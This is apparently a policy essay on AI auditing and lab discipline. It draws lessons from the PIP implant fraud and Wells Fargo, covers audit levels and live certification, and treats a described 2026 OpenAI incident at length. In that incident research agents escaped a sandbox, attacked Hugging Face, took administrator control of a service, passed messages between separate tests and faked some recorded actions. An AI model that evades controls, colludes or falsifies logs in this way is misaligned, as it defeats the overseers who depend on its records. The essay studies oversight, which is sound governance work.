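Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that PIP had hired. The approved design used medical silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand and prepared false records. The auditors didn't test any implants or look at PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. American inspectors visited in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell a different implant in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration sent the company a public warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults.

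Surgeons eventually reported that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. French government inspectors went to the site in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. Only then did PIP lose its certificate. It went out of business the same month, leaving some 300,000 women or more with its implants and almost no money to compensate them. (A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.)

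Many of the women sued the certifier instead. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it should have checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations once it had evidence that a device might not comply. National law would decide whether it owed patients damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that year because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence. In 2020, the same court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

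French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found the certifier liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's top civil court set that reversal aside in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the scandal broke, an appeal court in Paris found the certifier negligent.

The EU changed its rules before the courts had settled the law. Notified bodies must now inspect medical device makers without warning at least once every five years. AI auditors would also need to make unannounced inspections, since a lab that knows the date of an audit can turn on every monitor the night before.

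### Why withdrawal comes late

In both cases, outsiders found the problem after people had been hurt. PIP's auditors saw what PIP chose to show them, and the FAA depended on people whose careers were at Boeing. A certifier that withdraws a certificate also loses a customer and invites questions about why it issued the certificate. The costs to third parties grow as well. Airlines had to park almost 400 MAXs in March 2019. These pressures encourage certifiers to wait for proof. The FAA waited after the Lion Air crash, and 157 more people died in a second crash.

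Losing a certificate does the most damage when the law requires it and the company has little to sell besides the certified product. PIP met both conditions and collapsed. Boeing met only the first, and airlines had just one other large supplier. A developer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meets neither condition, unless its customers' contracts require the certificate. The speed of a suspension depends more on who has the power to impose it. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the robotaxi crash, and the decision did not depend on an auditor chosen or paid by Cruise.

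### A plan for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposes stronger inspections for the most advanced developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would rate on a four-level scale how much confidence readers should have in the result.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
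|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
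| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and hardware checks | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When it came out in January 2026, the top two levels weren't yet feasible.

A level 1 audit wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Its auditors could have correctly approved ChatGPT while an unreleased model ran in a poorly monitored sandbox. The paper calls this "portfolio blindness". Level 2 auditors would read some of the records of how staff handled alerts, so they might have noticed that nobody had clear authority to stop a test, but only if they happened to pick the right records. The value of the September accord's promise of outside auditors therefore depends heavily on the audit level.

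Auditors at the higher levels need access that companies rarely give. Under the proposal, they could work on company premises or on monitored laptops to protect trade secrets. They should draw unfavorable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. TÜV Rheinland could have applied such a rule if it had asked for PIP's invoices and PIP had refused.

Auditors would answer to a new oversight body, modeled on the one that has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. It could fine them or revoke their accreditation. The proposal would also create a safe harbor for auditors and independent researchers who test in good faith, protecting them from lawsuits and from losing their accounts with the developer, provided they disclose their findings responsibly. The condition matters because blanket immunity would have left PIP's victims with a bankrupt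 manufacturer and a certifier they couldn't sue.

### Old certificates and paying clients

A certificate describes a company on the day of the audit. *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, from the certifier ERM CVS, tells customers that the certificate shows a system was in place at that time and doesn't guarantee how the AI will perform. Developers may change a model's filters, tools or instructions every week, so an accurate finding can soon be out of date.

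Brundage et al. propose "live certification" in response. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would be flagged or downgraded when one of them changed materially. Automated checks would track the fastest-changing areas, while auditors would review slower-changing ones, such as management, once or twice a year. This seems right in principle, but they concede that there is no agreement on which changes are material. Counting every small update would teach customers to ignore the warnings, while counting only new models would let a developer switch off a monitor and keep its certificate.

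The other familiar objection is that the client pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. The proposal accepts much of this. It would bar lead auditors from owning a stake in the client, limit how much of their income comes from any one client, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It also says these steps may not be enough and lists other ways to fund audits, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. It recommends none of them, citing little evidence on how well they work.

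Some good evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and pollution is easier to measure than the quality of an AI sandbox. Still, a regulator could copy all three changes for AI at modest cost. If six developers paid $1 million each, the fund would cover a level 2 audit of each developer.

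### AI certificates so far

No certifier is publicly known to have suspended or withdrawn an AI certificate because of a safety lapse. ANAB's lists of suspended and withdrawn certifiers don't mention ISO/IEC 42001, though some certifiers that gave up their whole accreditation may have been accredited for it. ANAB lists only eight suspensions, six of them voluntary.

Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during tests, and others later took unintended actions on government websites. At the start of December 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still included the company's ISO/IEC 42001 entry, though the listing doesn't show whether the certificate is valid. It would not be surprising if Anthropic had kept the certificate, because the standard requires a process for handling AI risks, and a company that finds a failure, investigates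 it and corrects its procedures may be meeting that requirement. Schellman's auditors may have asked hard questions about the incidents, but outsiders can't tell because the audits are confidential.

The closest the AI industry has come to a certification scandal concerns data security. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for security certificates and sending clients to audit firms that approved reports without real checks (IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). The original post, deepdelver's *Delve*, describes becoming "compliant" mostly by saving forms that were already filled in. These are allegations, and they don't involve ISO/IEC 42001. If they are true, a leak exposed the problem before any accreditation body did.

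*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a public website where an oversight body would show each developer's auditor, the rules that apply to it and the latest conclusions.

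## Discipline inside companies: policies, investigations and staff surveys

An employer can respond to a careless engineer the same day, while an outside auditor may visit only once a year. AI developers have published a good deal about handling dangerous models, but much less about handling staff who break the rules for those models.

### Breaches of the safety frameworks

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff can report a breach, such as a manager skipping a required risk assessment, by name or anonymously. They can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer. If an investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The board receives an update on such reports every quarter, and hears promptly about a confirmed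 breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic can then choose whether to tell the public too.

The policy doesn't specify penalties, so the manager could face anything from a conversation to dismissal. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions about developing models, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. A complaint about the officer must also go to a board member, but an employee may not know that the officer approved the decision they are complaining about. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

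Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting breaches, which it updated in March 2026 to add more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help because few people want to accuse a colleague in a doubtful case. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the policy covers only breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public.

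Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Employees can report suspected breaches, and OpenAI promises proportional correction in much the same terms as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's SB 53, lists employees' warnings among the ways the company may learn of an incident. Response teams then look for the root cause and may hold a review afterward, steps that concern repairing systems more than judging people.

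Google DeepMind and Microsoft published versions of their frameworks in February 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the response plan for a model that nears a danger threshold goes to internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Under Microsoft's, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release a risky model, and staff can report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation. Neither version set penalties for staff.

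All four companies can still discipline people under their ordinary employment rules, so a breach can be punished even if the framework sets no penalties. But FINRA publishes guidelines from which a stockbroker can tell roughly what penalty a given lapse will bring. AI engineers have no similar guidelines, and neither do boards that want to know whether managers treat similar lapses alike.

### Just culture

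Aviation and medicine developed an approach to discipline called just culture to encourage people to admit their mistakes. The psychologist James Reason described it in 1997, and David Marx (2001) adapted it for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*. In its usual form, managers console a person who made an honest error, coach one who has slipped into a risky habit, and punish one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. The response does not depend on how much harm resulted.

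Suppose a monitor at an AI lab raises an alert on Friday because agents in supposedly separate tests are passing messages to each other. The person on call closes the alert without stopping anything. On Monday an engineer named Ana launches another hacking test on the same system.

| What Ana knew | Kind of lapse | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Her launch screen showed no alert | Honest error, if it was an error at all | Console Ana and make recent alerts visible at launch |
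| She saw the alert but assumed it was false, as her team usually does | Risky habit | Coach the whole team and cut the number of false alarms |
| She knew the agents were getting around their controls, and launched anyway to meet a deadline | Recklessness | Take away her right to launch tests, or dismiss her |

The person who closed the alert needs a separate assessment, and so does Ana's manager if the manager knew about the alert and insisted on the deadline.

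Investigators often ask whether another engineer with the same training and information would have done the same thing. If so, dismissing Ana won't achieve much, because her replacement will probably launch the next test in the same way. But investigators can excuse too much this way, because a whole team can share a careless habit, just as most tugboat owners once did without working radios. If everyone would have launched the test, investigators should examine the role of whoever let that become normal.

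The middle row is the hardest. In law, a risky habit is often negligence, and a regulator could fine the firm for it. Just culture is more lenient toward the individual, because people are more likely to admit to the habit if they expect coaching rather than dismissal. But the leniency has to end at some point. If Ana ignores another alert after being coached, she can no longer say she didn't understand the danger.

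The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has objected that the important question is who draws the line between these categories. That person is usually a manager, and managers have an interest in finding their subordinates at fault. A lab could reduce this problem by putting someone from outside Ana's chain of command on the panel.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI's staff faced a smaller version of Ana's case before the Hugging Face attack. On July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again the next day.

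OpenAI responded much more forcefully after July 19. It says it blocked the hacking test entirely on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locking away the family's weights, though it found another version still running on July 29. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model.

OpenAI now requires monitors that read a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On $100 million of computing, that is $20 million, or 20 times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The fine is probably too small to explain the spending,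 which more likely reflects fear of another attack or of losing customers and staff.

Despite these changes, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines also cover how to investigate a model's misbehavior. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

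### Whether anyone was held responsible

OpenAI hasn't publicly said whether it disciplined anyone over the missed warnings. Its technical report refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without naming them. The report records the June 27 advice that the test didn't need to stop, but not the reasons for it. OpenAI's remedy was to write clearer rules for handling alerts.

Under just culture, this would be the right response if the staff had made an honest error under vague rules. But an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI examined their conduct and excused it, or never examined it. OpenAI could clarify this without naming anyone by stating which of the three categories its investigators chose and why.

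The outside investigation didn't answer it either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents did, concentrating on the week from July 7, after the staff had let the June test continue. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, received over a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

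They found that agents had successfully faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. An engineer who relied on a record that an agent had altered would have made an honest error at most. To judge its staff fairly, a lab therefore needs a copy of what they saw at the time, stored where the agents can't reach it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

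The only dismissals publicly connected with the investigation were those of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI accused all three of repeatedly mishandling information and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

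The three describe their dismissals differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni gave a similar account and denied sharing any company secrets. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking safety concerns about the Astra model to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

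OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule and also be a nuisance to management. Outsiders can't see which mattered more. A company needs to protect its secrets, and publishing the details of a dismissal can be unfair to the person dismissed. But OpenAI could have given each of the dismissed employees written reasons and let someone independent review the decision. That review would be especially useful when the employee has just been investigating the company's own failure, because suspicion of retaliation is then strongest and colleagues are watching.

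### Fear of punishment

Hospitals have measured this kind of fear for years. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture* asks staff whether they feel their mistakes are held against them and whether they worry that errors go into their personnel files. In the 2018 results from about 630 hospitals, an average of 47% of answers to these questions were favorable. That was the lowest score of the 12 areas and only a few points higher than a decade earlier. The agency has since changed the questions, so later scores aren't comparable.

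Just culture was supposed to reduce this fear. But *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) found that most of the hospitals that responded had adopted it, while staff remained reluctant to report. Many hospitals may have adopted the language without changing their habits. It's also possible that without just culture, fear would have grown, and the study had no comparable group of hospitals to rule this out.

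Hospital managers gave more positive answers than other staff, which is a reason to be careful with a leader's assurance that employees can speak freely, even when it is sincere.

Open letters give a rougher idea of how much staff at AI labs fear retaliation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. About half signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Weeks earlier, it had emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic's policy now rules out any such promise that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

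In July 2026, by contrast, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a way to slow development. Many people at AI labs are evidently willing to speak up, but signing a general appeal with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting your own manager. Letters also attract people with strong views. A survey like the one hospitals use would reach everyone else, if an outside body ran it and kept the answers anonymous. The hospital questions would need few changes, and an auditor could compare the labs' scores from year to year.

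### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees for disclosing information that the employees reasonably believe shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate the problem.

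Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

When the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, the law requires the employee to show that a protected report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a good rule, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

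The protection has several limits:

- Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see an alert might not qualify, and neither might a contractor.
- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about a smaller accident would have to show a violation of SB 53 instead.
- Journalists and private research groups aren't on the list of recipients. Telling METR about a problem is therefore not a protected disclosure under this law, even where talking to METR is part of the job.

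The last limit is partly sensible, since some of these details would be dangerous to publish. The 2024 letter went further and called on companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. A middle course would be to protect disclosures to outside evaluators whom the company has already given access, and who have usually agreed to keep its secrets.

California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gaps by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or a manager. But much of what worries AI staff breaks no law, especially where a framework's promises are vague.

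### Taking back executives' bonuses

An engineer can lose a job over a lapse, while the executive who set the deadline may already have collected a bonus for meeting it. A clawback lets a company recover such pay. US securities law requires two kinds of clawback, and both apply only when a company corrects its published accounts.

The older rule, from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applies when misconduct led to the correction. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the company published the wrong figures. The newer rule, which the SEC adopted in 2022, requires listed companies to recover excess bonuses from all their top executives for the three financial years before the correction, whether or not anyone was at fault.

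Suppose an executive receives a $10 million bonus for reaching a revenue target, and corrected accounts show that the bonus should have been $7 million. The company must recover $3 million. If the executive instead reached the target by releasing a model without the promised tests, the revenue figures are correct and the rule requires no recovery. The rule also applies only to companies with listed securities, such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet.

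Boards can go further by writing safety into executives' contracts. Microsoft took a similar step for security in 2024. After hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through its systems, the company announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay that year still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. The reduction was about 7% of that total, which made it largely symbolic and a weak deterrent.

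A similar clause for AI would need a measure that executives can't easily manipulate. A bonus for having few incidents would reward them for switching off the lab's monitors. A safer bonus would depend on the share of tests that ran with the promised monitors, as checked by an auditor, and the board could recover it for several years if the records turned out to be false. Much of an AI executive's wealth is in shares, so the clause should cover shares as well as cash.

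### Would a company punish the haste it rewards?

Wells Fargo, an American bank, is a discouraging example of internal discipline. It set aggressive sales targets, and employees met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Over about five years the bank dismissed some 5,300 people for this, mostly junior staff and their immediate managers, but kept the targets in place. Some said they had lost their jobs after reporting the practice. The board began to recover pay from the executives in charge only after regulators made the scandal public in 2016, and it recovered another $75 million from two of them in 2017.

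The bank often disciplined its staff, but it punished them for the results of a policy that it kept rewarding. An AI lab could do the same by dismissing engineers who ignore alerts while promoting managers whose models are released first. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of having this kind of culture. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so the report is weak evidence about what the company rewards.

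The main argument for relying on internal discipline anyway is that insiders are usually the only people who see a lapse early. The OpenAI team saw agents misbehaving in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when no regulator, auditor or customer could have known about it. A manager who took that observation seriously could have stopped the tests in May, whereas an outside sanction would have come after the attack.

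Both arguments seem right, and they apply to different people. A company has good reason to correct an engineer who closes alerts too quickly, because the habit could do the company serious harm and is easy to correct. It has much less reason to punish a successful executive for moving too fast. Employers can therefore handle most lapses by ordinary staff, but someone outside the company should be able to check how they do it and should handle lapses by executives.

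An auditor could ask for the records of 50 alerts that staff closed without stopping a test, and check what the company did about each one. If the company always blames the engineer and never questions the manager who set the deadline, the board or a regulator should ask why.
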